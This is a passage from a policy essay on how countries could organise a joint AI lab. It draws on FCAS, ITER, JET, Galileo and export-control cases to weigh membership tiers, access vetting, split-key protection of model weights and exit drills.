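Experts make similar criticisms of FCAS. Pia Fuhrhop of the German research institute SWP, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), says that countries can't gain from scale if politics determines who does which work, and that cooperation fails anyway when they disagree on essential requirements. Chatham House's *The FCAS fighter jet looks like it's dead* (2026) criticises a European habit of giving too much weight to national prestige and domestic growth when buying weapons. The disagreement over requirements was probably enough by itself to end the fighter project. Merz openly doubted that Germany needed a new crewed fighter at all, and dividing the work differently would not have resolved that doubt.

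An AI lab could have a similar disagreement if one member wanted a model for cyber defence and another wanted one that worked well in its language in schools and hospitals. In Ai2's experiments, training data that improved maths made general knowledge worse, so the members couldn't simply ask for both. They would need to agree on what the model is for before assigning stages. The agreement should also state whether "leading" a stage includes the right to choose the contractors and withhold the code from the other members.

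### When a clean boundary saves time

FCAS can also support the opposite conclusion, that the partners should have separated their work more. The worst quarrel was over the fighter, which two rival companies had to design together, while the combat cloud may outlast it. In *After FCAS* (2026), a paper from the Brussels research centre CSDS, Björn Fägersten suggests a modular approach. Countries could keep their autonomy over aircraft and cooperate on underlying technologies such as engines or a digital network connecting different aircraft, sensors and weapons. They would have to agree on how the parts connect, but not on whether the aircraft should be able to land on a carrier.

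A good general argument for giving each country its own stage is that if two parts of a product hardly depend on each other, the people making them don't need to talk much, and making them attend the same meetings wastes their time. Researchers call the tendency of organisations to resemble their products "mirroring". In 2016, Lyra Colfer and Carliss Baldwin reviewed 142 studies and found that mirroring was common within companies and across industries, though not universal. But where technology changed quickly, companies tended to do better if they also understood parts they didn't make. Open collaborative projects, most of them in software, often didn't follow the pattern at all, which digital tools made possible.

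AI training changes quickly, so the exception matters more here than the rule. Even if each country has its own module, Japan would be wise to keep a few people who understand how datasets are made. They could ask Canada better questions and notice when an interface no longer suited the work. The open projects are less useful as a guide for a lab with secrets. People in those projects could coordinate by reading code they hadn't worked on, which role-based access is meant to prevent for many people in the lab.

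In AI training, a clean boundary between teams saves time when both sides can describe in writing what crosses it, the description stays valid for at least one generation of models, and the receiving team can check the delivery without first running its own stage. A data centre that supplies processor time comes close to meeting these conditions, as does a team that tests finished models for dangerous abilities using its own unpublished questions. Training separate FlexOlmo experts also comes close once the members have agreed on the public model. Collecting and transcribing Norwegian radio archives would meet the conditions, but deciding how much of that material to put in the training mixture would not.

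Choosing the data mixture and tuning reinforcement learning currently meet none of these conditions. Even a detailed specification may not prevent disputes, as ITER found with its vacuum vessel.

The lab can use the log of questions to judge whether a particular boundary is clean enough to put the teams on either side at different sites. At the first Lucent department, a change that crossed sites took almost eight days longer than one that didn't. At that rate, five requests a year between evaluation and infrastructure would add at most 39 days of waiting, and much of that wouldn't delay other work. But if 200 requests a year pass between data and pretraining, those two teams should probably be in the same building.

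## Setting membership tiers without driving members out

If data and pretraining share a building because they depend on each other so heavily, the countries that staff them will learn far more than a country that tests finished models elsewhere. In the five-member lab with national modules, Norway does the testing. After five years, its 100 staff could write excellent tests but couldn't build a model, and Norway would have paid more than half of its share in cash. Norway would in effect belong to a lower membership tier, even if all five countries were equal members under the treaty.

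With mixed teams, tiers arise when access by role becomes access by nationality. Sometimes a government insists on this, as the Americans did when they kept British scientists out of the plutonium groups at Los Alamos. It can also happen unintentionally. If Canada and Japan had the most experienced engineers when the lab opened, those engineers would fill most of the need-to-know groups, and people from the other countries would have little chance to gain the experience that might qualify them to join.

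A lab can't simply abolish this kind of tier, because it also protects the lab's recipe. A group limited to two of the five members is less likely to include people from a departing member, because the other three have nobody in it.

The lab can still choose which members to leave out of which groups. Suppose it has five members and ten groups, each limited to two members. It could rotate them so that every member belongs to four groups, or it could put the same two members in all ten. If all members are equally likely to leave, a departing member would know the secrets of four groups on average either way, so concentrating the secrets in two countries would create a second tier without making them any safer on average.

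The answer changes if one member is much more likely to leave. If Sweden has a 15% chance of leaving each year and the others have a 3% chance each, then with rotation the lab can expect departing members to take the secrets of 1.08 groups a year. If the lab keeps Sweden out and shares the ten groups among the other four, the figure falls to 0.6. But being kept out might make Sweden, which has the processors, more likely to leave.

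### Unequal pay at the Joint European Torus

The Joint European Torus (JET), the fusion experiment in Oxfordshire, had mixed teams and a pay dispute that lasted more than 20 years. Its 1978 statutes put staff from all the member countries in one project team under one director, but gave them different employers. Staff supplied by the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), the host organisation, stayed on its terms. The European Commission hired those supplied by other members and gave them temporary contracts with European pay. The difference formally depended on which organisation sent someone rather than on nationality, but in practice it separated the British from nearly everyone else.

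Watts (1992), in *Scientists in pay dispute win support*, reported that the 250 Britons earned between £15,000 and £25,000 on average, while colleagues on Commission contracts earned between £30,000 and £50,000. The UKAEA replied that its salaries compared well with those of scientists elsewhere in Britain, but that didn't help an engineer whose colleague earned twice as much for the same job. Based on the midpoint of each range, matching the Commission salaries would have cost about £5 million a year.

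An early court challenge by British staff failed in January 1987, when the European Court of Justice upheld the arrangement in *Ainsworth*. The Court of First Instance's *Eagle and Others v Commission* (2004) recounts that the ruling rested on JET being a research project of limited duration and on the UKAEA's position as host, which was unlike any other member's. In March 1987, according to Hansard (1987), a speaker in the House of Lords said that nobody could maintain morale with such a gap. The government's spokesman answered that the case had been against JET's council and the Commission, not the British government or the UKAEA.

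JET then ran longer than the court's reasoning had assumed, as its members extended the project three times, eventually to the end of 1999. British staff held one-day strikes in the summer of 1992, and an independent panel recommended offering them Commission contracts. Watts thought the better chance of a job on the Continent after JET closed might matter even more to them than the money. But in June 1994 JET's director refused one applicant a Commission contract, and the Court of First Instance heard that case in 1996.

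In the same year, the court ruled in another case, Altmann, that the unequal treatment was illegal. It found that staff entered through the same competitions, worked under the same director and won promotion on merit, regardless of who nominally employed them. It also found that the labour conflict had disrupted JET's work. The British applicants still got no compensation, because the court didn't consider the breach serious enough.

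New statutes in October 1998 ended the two kinds of contract. Every member now lent its staff on their home terms of employment, and JET added an allowance. The members removed the tier by closing the better contracts to newcomers rather than opening them to the British. Two people in the same job could still earn different amounts.

Even this didn't end the pay dispute. *Dispute threatens JET extension* (Physics World, May 1999) reported that it was back in court and that some countries might refuse to sign a three-year extension because of it. The extension went ahead under a different structure, in which the UKAEA ran the machine and scientists employed by their own countries came for short visits to do experiments. Derek Stork, who ran one of JET's heating systems, had warned that the programme could become less coherent without a dedicated team. The permanent mixed team was gone by the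 time the pay dispute faded, though it isn't clear how much the dispute influenced the change.

JET also had engineers, technicians and draughtsmen who ranked below both groups. It hired them through outside companies on one-year contracts, and renewed some of these for a decade or more. In July 2007 the court ordered the Commission to pay more than 100 of them almost £30 million, a little under £300,000 each on average. Monckton Chambers' *£30m Damages against the Commission* (2007), by the barristers who represented them, quotes the court's finding of "long-term discrimination". A joint AI lab could repeat this mistake with contractors who label data or maintain its machines.

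Britain never left JET over pay, and in 1999 Physics World still called JET the world's leading fusion experiment, so a project can survive this kind of unfairness for a long time. But the people who suffered from it couldn't withdraw Britain. Only their government could do that, and it had the site and its jobs to lose. The researchers also had few other places to do their research, unlike AI engineers.

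### Britain's place in Galileo

Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, shows what can happen when a country drops to a lower tier. Anyone can use Galileo's ordinary signal, but RUSI's *Brexit in Space* describes its encrypted signal, the Public Regulated Service, as open only to EU member states, for authorised users such as the police and emergency services. Britain was in the higher tier and had invested €1.4 billion, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Brexit Effects Extend to Medium-Earth Orbit*.

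EU rules excluded non-member countries from classified and security-sensitive work, and Britain would become a non-member when it left. Its exclusion began before then. In May 2018, Euronews (2018) quoted an industry editor who said the Commission was already leaving Britain out of certain security discussions. In June, European Space Agency member states agreed to buy the next phase of the system, and British companies couldn't bid for the contracts.

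Britain asked to keep nearly everything it had in Galileo as an EU member. LSE's *Britain will be scrambling hard to put Galileo at the centre* (2018) lists full access to the encrypted service, a part in its design and seats on the committees that make decisions about it. Norway and Switzerland already took part in Galileo from outside the EU, through cooperation agreements. Horten, who examined those agreements, thought Britain might end up with only observer status.

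Neither side gave way. After the G20 summit in Buenos Aires later that year, SpaceWatch.Global reported that Theresa May, then prime minister, had said Britain would find alternatives because the Commission had barred it from full involvement. British participation ended on 1 January 2021, though phones in Britain can still use the ordinary signal, as Inside GNSS's *Brexit Archives* notes.

Britain first planned its own satellite navigation system, which many observers expected to resemble Galileo. But by September 2020 the government was looking for "new and alternative ways" to provide navigation, according to Inside GNSS's *The Rocky Road to a UK GNSS*. The EU lost a large contributor and some experienced bidders, and moved a backup security centre from England to Spain. Britain almost certainly lost more, because the EU still had a working system.

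Britain had already voted to leave the EU for other reasons before it faced a lower tier in Galileo. But having helped to pay for and build the encrypted service, it preferred going without Galileo to staying as a junior partner. Norway, which had never been in the higher tier, accepted partial membership and, according to Euronews, was still asking for access to the encrypted service in 2018. Governments seem to resent demotion much more than a low starting position. A joint AI lab should therefore decide what a demoted member keeps before anyone knows which member that will be.

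### Rules that screen staff by nationality

A non-member country's rules can also create tiers in a joint lab. The American International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) govern defence technology, even after it has reached a factory abroad. They particularly affect dual nationals and third-country nationals. CRARR, a Canadian anti-racism organisation, explains that dual nationals hold the nationality of their employer's country and another one, while third-country nationals don't hold the nationality of their employer's country.

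Canadian Lawyer's *Right v. Might* (2008) reports that Canadian companies quietly moved or suspended employees who also held the nationality of one of the 26 countries on a US embargo list. But Canadian human rights law prohibited employers from asking about citizenship or ethnic background when hiring, so a company that obeyed one country's law risked breaking the other's.

General Motors of Canada used American data to make military vehicles. It sent six workers home with pay because of their citizenship, though all were Canadian citizens or permanent residents. The company later took them back but didn't apply for American clearances for them, so they had to do other work or do their own jobs with restricted access to information. Under a settlement in July 2007, according to HR Reporter, General Motors paid each of them an undisclosed sum, and the division's new owner promised to make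 reasonable efforts to get clearances in future.

In another case, Bell Helicopter accepted a Haitian-born man as an intern and then told him that his place of birth disqualified him. He had been a Canadian citizen for almost 30 years. Bell settled in January 2008, and Quebec's human rights commission invited other people in his position to come forward. By then the United States had agreed to let dual nationals in Canada's defence department handle the technology if they had clearance. It extended this permission to three more government bodies in June 2008, but not to private companies.

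Companies sometimes exclude more people than the law requires. JD Supra's *DOJ Settles with Honda Aircraft on Discrimination Claim Related to Export Controls* explains that the American government has long held that export rules don't justify a blanket refusal to hire non-citizens. But the head of a small aircraft repair firm in Winnipeg told *Canadian Lawyer* that the penalties for breaking export rules made employers think hard about hiring anyone they suspected of having a second nationality. A joint lab's security staff would feel similar pressure, since governments would blame them for a leak but might never hear about a good engineer they had wrongly excluded.

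Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) explains that under one section of ITAR, the American arms export rules, nationality alone no longer rules out access. An employer can rely on a clearance from the host government or screen people for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there or continuing business ties. This screening is still harder on someone with parents in Beijing than on someone with parents in Toronto, but it at least depends on what the person does.

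### AI researchers caught by nationality rules

On 12 June 2026 the American government used a much blunter test, nationality, to restrict access to two AI models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports an order to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign staff, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't tell its users apart by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The government lifted it on 30 June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*.

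The order lasted only 18 days, but any joint lab that rents American models should take it seriously. If the five-member lab had run its AI agents on Mythos 5, all 500 staff would have lost the agents overnight, no matter how carefully it had balanced its membership tiers.

A lasting restriction would affect a large part of the field. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. It also cites a report by The Information that officials had considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from the most advanced models, until the industry objected. *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026) reports that two Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Mike Lee, have urged the energy secretary to restrict access to the national laboratories for Chinese nationals, who made more than 5,000 visits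 in the 2025 fiscal year.

Evidence that such policies make AI researchers leave is harder to find. The clearest case is in *My infant year as an AI researcher* (Yao, 2025), a physicist's account of leaving Anthropic after less than a year and joining Google DeepMind ten days later. Yao attributes about 40% of the decision to Anthropic's statements about China, especially a public announcement that called the country an "adversarial nation". Yao believed that most people at the company would disagree with the phrase, but still saw no way to stay. The rest of the decision involved internal matters that Yao couldn't discuss.

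Yao is one person, and there seems to be no public count of researchers who have left for similar reasons. The Quincy Institute argues in a brief that exclusion by nationality pushes talent elsewhere, which is plausible but hard to measure. Yao doesn't describe losing access to anything, so a joint lab could follow fair access rules and still lose people because of what a member country's ministers say about those people's home country.

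Whole countries worry about exclusion too. When the European Commission promised a "CERN for AI" in 2025, a spokeswoman told Swissinfo that such an initiative would normally be for EU countries, and that the comparison with CERN was symbolic and didn't imply a role for Switzerland, where CERN is based (*Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*). Switzerland had two leading technical universities and the world's seventh most powerful supercomputer at the time.

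Andrea Rizzoli, who directs an AI institute in Lugano, feared that the EU would treat AI as it treats cyber security, where it already excludes non-members from some projects. Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations was more hopeful, because nobody had yet chosen the sites. Switzerland was partly responsible for its position, since its government hadn't opened talks with Brussels about joining. All seven of EFAI's founders are EU members.

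### Why a lab might want tiers anyway

Without tiers, a country like Switzerland usually stays outside. Petropoulos and colleagues propose starting their European lab with EU and EEA countries and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. They suggest that tiers could later let more countries join while protecting sensitive technology.

Suppose a sixth country would pay the five-member lab 100 credits, half a full share, for some posts in evaluation and a licence to run the finished models. If the lab offers only full membership, the five must either give a country they don't yet trust access to every stage or do without its money and staff. The country might also prefer the smaller commitment, because a hesitant government could try out the lab without tying its AI policy to it, and its parliament may find half a share easier to approve.

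Tiers based on money are probably easier for members to accept than tiers based on trust. Intelsat gave its members votes according to their investment, so a country could see what a bigger vote would cost. A government put in a lower tier because others distrust it can't buy its way into a higher one, and may never learn what it did wrong. If a lower tier becomes permanent, its members may decide that they are subsidising other countries' AI industries.

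The table shows how the five-member lab might define three tiers.

| Tier | What the member gets | Where its staff can work | How it moves up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | A vote, and a permanent licence to run the models | Any role, with no post reserved by nationality | – |
| Associate | A vote on matters other than security, and the same licence | Evaluation, hardware, and data work outside the need-to-know groups | Three years of full payment and two passed security inspections |
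| Observer | Test results and early warnings of dangerous abilities | Short visits to evaluation | Signs the security rules and pays half a share |

A lab can restrict who learns the recipe and still share its models generously, which is why associates get a permanent licence. A government that gets a useful model each year has something to show its parliament. Until the lab trusts its associates more, it could keep the weights and run the models for them on its own machines.

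### Making the lower tier tolerable

Unequal pay is the easiest of these problems to solve, because it only takes money. The lab should pay everyone who does the same job the same salary, including people from a lower tier. If a government lends an engineer who earns €70,000 at home for a post that pays €150,000, the lab can add the other €80,000. Contractors who do the same work for years should get the same terms. Some governments will object that their engineers won't want to come home to a pay cut. The UKAEA also once objected to its people leaving for Commission contracts, but it had dropped the objection by 1996.

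The criteria for access should be public and should become stricter as the possible damage increases. Just Security describes a version for American companies in which most employees need only a check of their legal status and of official watch lists. People who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities need a review of their foreign contacts, and the few who could move the model weights need closer, continuing scrutiny. A joint lab would have to adapt this, since "foreign" means something different to each member. It could ask everyone, whatever their nationality, whether they have obligations to any government, including the one that sent them.

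An associate's route to full membership needs a deadline for a decision as well as a list of conditions. If an associate has paid for three years and passed its inspections, the full members should have to vote within, say, six months and publish their reasons if they refuse. No single member should have a veto, because a government could use it to settle an unrelated dispute. Individuals should also have a route to promotion. An engineer from an associate country who takes a lab contract and passes the stricter vetting could become eligible for the sensitive roles before her country does. The lab would gain more good people this way, but her government would also have a reason to try to win her over.

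Appeals are the hardest part, because the evidence against someone may be secret. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Commission des droits de la personne et des droits de la jeunesse* describes a Canadian pilot of Pakistani origin whom Bombardier refused to train, even in Quebec, because American authorities had excluded him for security reasons they never disclosed. They lifted the exclusion four years later, again without explanation. According to LexBlog, the court found in 2015 that Bombardier hadn't discriminated against him, but it cautioned companies that feel compelled to follow foreign authorities' decisions.

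American companies face a similar problem with their own staff. California law lets employees request a copy of certain background reports about them, and a specialist in economic espionage told the Senate that companies shouldn't share a counterintelligence assessment with the candidate. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation. In a joint lab, this arrangement would let one member block another member's citizens without explaining why.

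A better arrangement would be to have three reviewers from different member countries, none from the objecting country or the engineer's own. They would have clearance to see the evidence and would have to decide within 30 days. If a government won't show them its evidence, its objection should lapse, except perhaps when the engineer is one of the few people who can copy the weights. She should at least be told what kind of concern it was, such as money, family ties or a past employer. The lab should keep paying her at the same grade while she waits, as General Motors did for the workers it sent home, and give her the same job back if she wins.

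## Combining the two designs and choosing between them

Equal pay and fair appeals make a design easier for members to accept, but they don't change what a member takes with it or what work stops when it leaves. To change that, a lab can combine national modules with mixed teams, or use one design for its secrets and another for everything else.

### Two owners for each stage

In the five-member lab, each country could keep its own stage and become the second owner of another. Every stage would still have 100 staff, 50 from each owner.

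| Stage | First owner | Second owner |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Canada | Norway |
| Pretraining | Japan | Canada |
| Post-training | South Korea | Japan |
| Computing infrastructure | Sweden | South Korea |
| Evaluation | Norway | Sweden |

The countries form a ring, because each one shares a stage with two neighbours. A stage loses both owners only if two neighbours leave. Each member has a 14.1% chance of leaving within five years, and there are ten possible pairs of members, so the chance that exactly two leave is:

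10 × 0.141² × 0.859³ ≈ 12.6%

Half of the ten pairs are neighbours, so the case where exactly two members leave contributes 6.3%. If three or more leave, at least two of them must be neighbours, which adds 2.3%. The total is 8.6%, compared with 53% when each stage has one owner.

This assumes that the lab never replaces an owner. If it could train a new one within a year, it would lose a stage only when the remaining owner also left during that year. The chance that some member leaves is about 14% each year, and the chance that one of its two neighbours also leaves within a year is 6%. The chance of losing a stage is therefore 0.8% a year, or about 4% over five years.

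A departing member would know two stages, however, so it would leave with 40% of the lab's sensitive items instead of 20%. That is about as much as it would learn in mixed teams where two or three people know each item. Canada and Japan, which have no working hours in common, would share pretraining. Norway would help choose the training data and also write tests for the model, so Sweden should keep some test questions to itself.

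On the other hand, two stages can work together more easily when they share a member. For example, Canadians who work on pretraining can ask Canadians who work on data why it has so few tables. Boundaries between stages that now share an owner account for 23 of the 40 points in the dependency matrix.

Countries that might leave together shouldn't be neighbours in the ring. If they are, they should at least share the stage that is easiest to replace. For example, if Norway and Sweden are likely to act together, they should share evaluation.

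### ITER's superconducting wire

Six ITER members agreed to make the same component, a superconducting wire of niobium-tin. The wire was for ITER's toroidal field coils, the large magnets around the reactor chamber. The 18 coils and one spare needed hundreds of tonnes of it, but world production before ITER didn't exceed 15 tonnes a year, according to ITER's *Team work celebrated at last Conductor Meeting*. China, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States seem to have shared the work mainly to make enough wire and because each government wanted to use its own industry. Insurance against a member leaving was at most a side benefit.

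Vostner, Jewell and Pong (2017), in *Statistical analysis of the Nb3Sn strand production*, describe how eight suppliers could make one product. The specification set out what the wire had to do, such as how much current it had to carry, but left the manufacturing process to the supplier. The suppliers split evenly between two processes. To qualify, a supplier's wire had to pass a test as part of a full-size conductor, the finished cable in its steel jacket. Each test took roughly three months and there were about 140 lengths, so ITER couldn't test them all this way. Instead, it relied on measurements from every batch of wire. The members' own laboratories rechecked all of the samples at first and about a quarter by the end.

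The suppliers made more than 500 tonnes, although the coils nominally needed 384. Most of the excess was lost during cabling or used for samples, and only several tonnes were a reserve, so the difference is a poor measure of how much extra material sharing the work required. Conductors for all of ITER's magnets account for 13% of the project's credits, but that figure mostly reflects how much material the magnets need.

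Much of the burden was coordination. The members' agencies signed 11 procurement arrangements with ITER for conductors between 2007 and 2009, and ITER's *Six years later and still delivering* reports that they met twice a year to compare problems. By the time they had made 100 tonnes of wire, their shared database held more than 69,000 entries, according to ITER's *Toroidal field strand production reaches 100-tonne mark*. ITER saw the main difficulty as getting six agencies and their suppliers to follow a common quality programme.

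Wire production ran from 2008 to 2015 and met the original schedule. ITER's *The end of a nine-year journey* reports that the last conductor for these coils was finished on time in December 2016, when an Italian consortium jacketed American cable in steel tubes from Japan. Sharing the work also made the project less dependent on some members. US ITER's *Toroidal Field Coil Conductor* (2026) reports that the United States supplied enough conductor for slightly more than one coil. The other five producers could probably have made that amount if the United States had left.

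ITER's vacuum vessel, which Europe and South Korea shared, went much worse than the wire, probably because its sectors have to fit together to within millimetres, while each supplier's wire only had to pass a test. A joint AI lab should therefore expect two owners to work well for collecting data or writing test questions, where each can deliver separately. Nobody can test half of a pretraining run on its own, so two owners of pretraining would have to work as one mixed team or take turns, with Japan training one model and Canada the next.

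Even with wire, know-how didn't transfer easily. At one factory, the wire suddenly began to break more often, though the manufacturing process hadn't changed. Vostner and colleagues attribute this mainly to a rearrangement of the factory floor. A second owner that only reads the first owner's notes would miss things like that, so both owners have to keep doing the work.

### A shared core with national post-training

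Another combination puts data, pretraining and the training software in a mixed core and lets every member do its own post-training. Abecassis and colleagues recommend something close to this. They compare the shared model to a public utility or a transport network, which private firms use without having to build their own.

In the five-member lab, the core would deliver the base model to every country. Norway could turn it into a tutor that speaks good Norwegian, and South Korea could train it to find software flaws. The members wouldn't have to agree on one finished model, although they would still argue about the data mixture. If Canada left, the other members could continue their post-training. Canada would take its own post-training methods, which were never the lab's secrets, and whatever its staff had learned in the core.

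It would also take the base model, because a member normally needs the model's weights to post-train it. The core could keep the weights on its own machines and let members send in training jobs, but then every member would depend on whichever country hosts those machines.

Running a stage five times takes a lot of computing time. Ai2 spent nine days on Olmo 3's main post-training, so four extra versions would have taken another 36 days. Including the 21 days of reinforcement learning that Ai2 added later, they would have taken 120 days, more than twice as long as pretraining. Those runs need fewer processors than pretraining, but duplicating them will take more computing time if labs keep shifting it towards reinforcement learning.

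The extra teams also add boundaries between stages. Post-training's boundaries with data and pretraining score 10 points in the dependency matrix. Five post-training teams raise that to 50, more than the total for five national modules. The real burden would be smaller, because one set of notes on the base model can serve all five teams. But those notes have to be detailed, so every member receives much of the core's recipe.

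The lab also loses control over how the finished models behave. If one member trains its version to help with cyberattacks, the others share responsibility for the underlying model. The agreement should require each version to pass the lab's evaluation before a member releases it, although a government that wants a secret version for its own use could ignore this requirement.

### Mixed teams with a few locked secrets

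A lab can also mix every team, let people see nearly everything in their own stage, and restrict perhaps ten items out of 500 to need-to-know groups. Each group might have three people from two countries. If any one country left, the lab would still have someone who knew each restricted item, and there would be a 40% chance that the departing country's staff knew any given one.

Suppose the ten locked items account for 80% of the recipe's value, and that every member knows all the others. A departing member would take:

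(0.4 × 80%) + (1 × 20%) = 52% of the value

Without the groups, it would take everything. Locking the other 490 items in the same way would reduce the figure only from 52% to 40% and would make ordinary work much harder. The ten locks provide four-fifths of the protection that locking all 500 items would, with a small part of the disruption.

This depends on choosing the right ten. If they held only 30% of the value, a departing member would take 82% of the total. The lab should review the list after every training run, when it knows which methods made a difference, and unlock an item whenever it locks a new one. Otherwise the list will grow, because nobody gets into trouble for locking too much.

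### A contractor and split weights

The members could also pay a company to develop the model instead of building their own lab. MacAskill sets out a version of this in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle most matters alone. Major decisions, including the choice of company, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders.

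MacAskill mainly wants to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has succeeded. Half of the computing power would be outside the country, and the leaders of all the founding members would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) would be needed to decrypt them.

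The proposal doesn't specify a method, but a standard one is secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979. The lab encrypts the weights with a key, which is just a large number, and splits the key instead of the file. It hides the key in a formula with five other numbers chosen at random:

f(x) = key + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Each founder gets the value of f at a different point, and the key is f(0). Any six values are enough to work out the whole formula, but with only five, every possible key is still equally likely (in practice, the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number). If Canada left, the other eight could still open the weights, but if four founders left, the remaining five couldn't. The lab should therefore choose a new key after each departure, share it among the remaining members, and delete copies of the weights encrypted with the old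 key.

Splitting the key protects only the stored copy. A processor normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and during training they exist in readable form and change with every step. The country that hosts the machines might then be able to copy the weights. The shutdown switches are meant to deter this, but if any founder could use one alone, each of the nine could stop the work. Requiring two or three founders to act together would be safer.

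Split weights also do nothing to protect the recipe, because the company's engineers know how they trained the model and could do it again for anyone with enough processors. If the company were American, the other eight founders would own shares in a model they couldn't reproduce. Canada would take almost none of the recipe if it left, while the United States would take nearly all of it. MacAskill worries most about that second case, even though the average share taken over nine equally likely departures is only 11%.

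The members could reduce this risk by requiring the company, in its contract, to place engineers from other founding countries in every team and to keep its code and training logs in an archive that the project controls. A company would probably resist both conditions, since its methods are its product. Forethought describes the proposal as work in progress and "almost certainly off-base in the specifics", so it may be unfair to expect it to settle this.

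| Combination | Share of the recipe a leaver takes | What still stops |
|---|---|---|
| Two owners per stage | 40% | A stage, if two neighbours leave |
| Shared core, national post-training | Much of the core's, plus the base model | The core, if its host leaves |
| Mixed teams, ten locked items | 52% of the value, if the lab picks well | Computing, if the host leaves |
| Contractor and split weights | Almost none, or nearly all if the company's country leaves | Development, if the company's country leaves |

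### Five questions in order

A lab can choose between these arrangements by answering five questions. The order matters, because an early answer can make a later problem much smaller.

1. Is the lab open or secret? If it publishes its weights, data and code, it can mix its teams freely and skip the need-to-know groups. If it publishes only papers, it should count itself as secret. A lab that is open now but may not stay open should at least keep a record of who has worked on what.

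2. How likely is exit? Suppose second owners slow the lab by 5%, or three months in five years, and reduce the time needed to recover from a departure from 17 months to four. They then save 13 months per departure. In the five-member lab, they are worth having if each member's chance of leaving is above about 1% a year. If one member is much more likely to leave than the rest, it should never be the sole owner of anything.

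3. Which stage has only one capable member? Naming a second owner on paper won't weaken that country's bargaining position. The lab should mix that stage first, pay the country to train the others if necessary, and settle this before work starts.

4. Who hosts the computers? There should be at least two host countries, with training software that runs in both, and the main host shouldn't also own pretraining or have the only administrators who can restart a run.

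5. How much delay is tolerable? If a few weeks matter, the people who work on data, pretraining and post-training should be in one building, even if some governments wanted a site at home. If the lab can wait months for a result, it can afford second owners in different time zones and a slower, fairer process for access.

Cost isn't on the list because it depends on the other answers. If a lab can't afford the design it chooses, it should probably build a smaller model before giving up its second host.

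### An open European lab and a secret allied project

EFAI is a good example of an open lab, provided it keeps to the open science that the Élysée announced. If a member left, the lab would then lose researchers, money and computing time but few secrets, and those losses are easier to plan for. Several of its seven founders have strong AI researchers, so more than one of them could probably staff each stage.

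The computers need more attention. European projects can already spread their work over several countries. OpenEuroLLM (2025) received more than 10 million GPU hours on four public supercomputers: LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy, Jupiter in Germany and MareNostrum 5 in Spain. EFAI expects ten times that amount each year. It should divide these hours so that no host provides more than about a third, and regularly test that a run started in one country can continue in another.

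EFAI does long-term research, so it can tolerate more delay than a company can. Its best choice is probably mixed teams at one or two sites, with post-training left to members and their companies. It needs only one small need-to-know group, for dangerous test results and unpublished test questions.

The same questions lead to a different answer for MacAskill's project, which is secret. Both the weights and the recipe need protection, which rules out giving every member a base model. Members may be unlikely to leave in the early years, when none of them has much to gain from it. The temptation to leave grows as the model improves, and it is greatest for the United States, which would already have half the computers and probably the company. The United States is also the founder most likely to be the only one able to run the largest pretraining jobs.

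The project could tolerate very little delay if it had competitors. Abecassis and colleagues note that some freely available models nearly match the best closed ones in certain abilities after about three months. A project that lost 17 months to a departure would be guarding a model worse than the ones anyone could download. MacAskill proposes trying to avoid the race by having members ban large training runs outside the project, and he hopes for a lead big enough to allow pauses of a few months. If that worked, the project could tolerate more delay, but designing it on that assumption would be risky.

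| Question | Open European lab | Secret allied project |
|---|---|---|
| Open or secret? | Open | Secret, both weights and recipe |
| How likely is exit? | Possible, but a leaver takes little | Less likely at first, more tempting later |
| Stage with one capable member | Probably none | The largest pretraining runs |
| Who hosts the computers? | Several public centres | The United States has half |
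| Tolerable delay | Months | Weeks, unless the ban on rivals holds |
| Best design | Mixed teams, national post-training | Mixed core, ten locked items, split weights, second pretraining site |

The secret project should therefore use mixed teams even if a company runs them, with a few locked items and split weights. It should also have a second pretraining site outside the United States. Engineers from several founding members would train a smaller model there from the archive every few months, so that the project could continue without its strongest member. This would spread the recipe to more countries, a drawback the open lab doesn't have. Without the second site, though, the other eight founders could stop the United States from opening the stored weights but could not build a model themselves.

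American negotiators might refuse the second site for this reason. The other countries would then have to decide whether shares and a veto are worth the money. They might be if the alternative is no influence, but the founders should admit that they are buying access to an American project.

### The exit drill

A lab can test whichever design it chooses before any member country leaves. In an exit drill, the lab operates for a week as if one member had left. Members should take turns on a published schedule, because a government chosen without warning might take it as a threat.

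On Monday morning, administrators close the accounts of everyone the member has sent. Those people move to a separate room with an observer. The others then attempt a fixed set of jobs:

- restart a small training run from a saved copy
- find a fault that the organisers have hidden in a dataset
- rebuild part of the absent member's work from the archive
- open encrypted weights without that member's part of the key
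- approve an urgent change to someone's access

If the remaining staff get stuck, they can send a question to the separate room, and the observer records it before anyone answers. Each question that only the absent staff can answer points to knowledge that the lab would have lost. The record should also show how long each job stopped and whether the answer was in the archive but nobody could find it.

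The lab can measure leakage by asking the people in the room to write down, from memory, as much as they can about a few sensitive items, such as the data mixture. A small group with access to those items then compares the notes with the real values. This is more reliable than counting who had permission, since people forget some things they were shown and learn others in conversation. The notes are dangerous too, so the lab should destroy them the same day.

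In the five-member lab, a drill would take 100 people away from their normal work for a week. At €200,000 a year each, that would cost about €385,000, less than leaving the processors idle for a day at the scale EFAI plans. The lab shouldn't switch off the host's machines during a main run, so it can hold most of the host's drill on paper and move one small job to another country. Paper is also the best way to test the departure of two members at once, because there are ten possible pairs and no lab would spend ten weeks on full drills.

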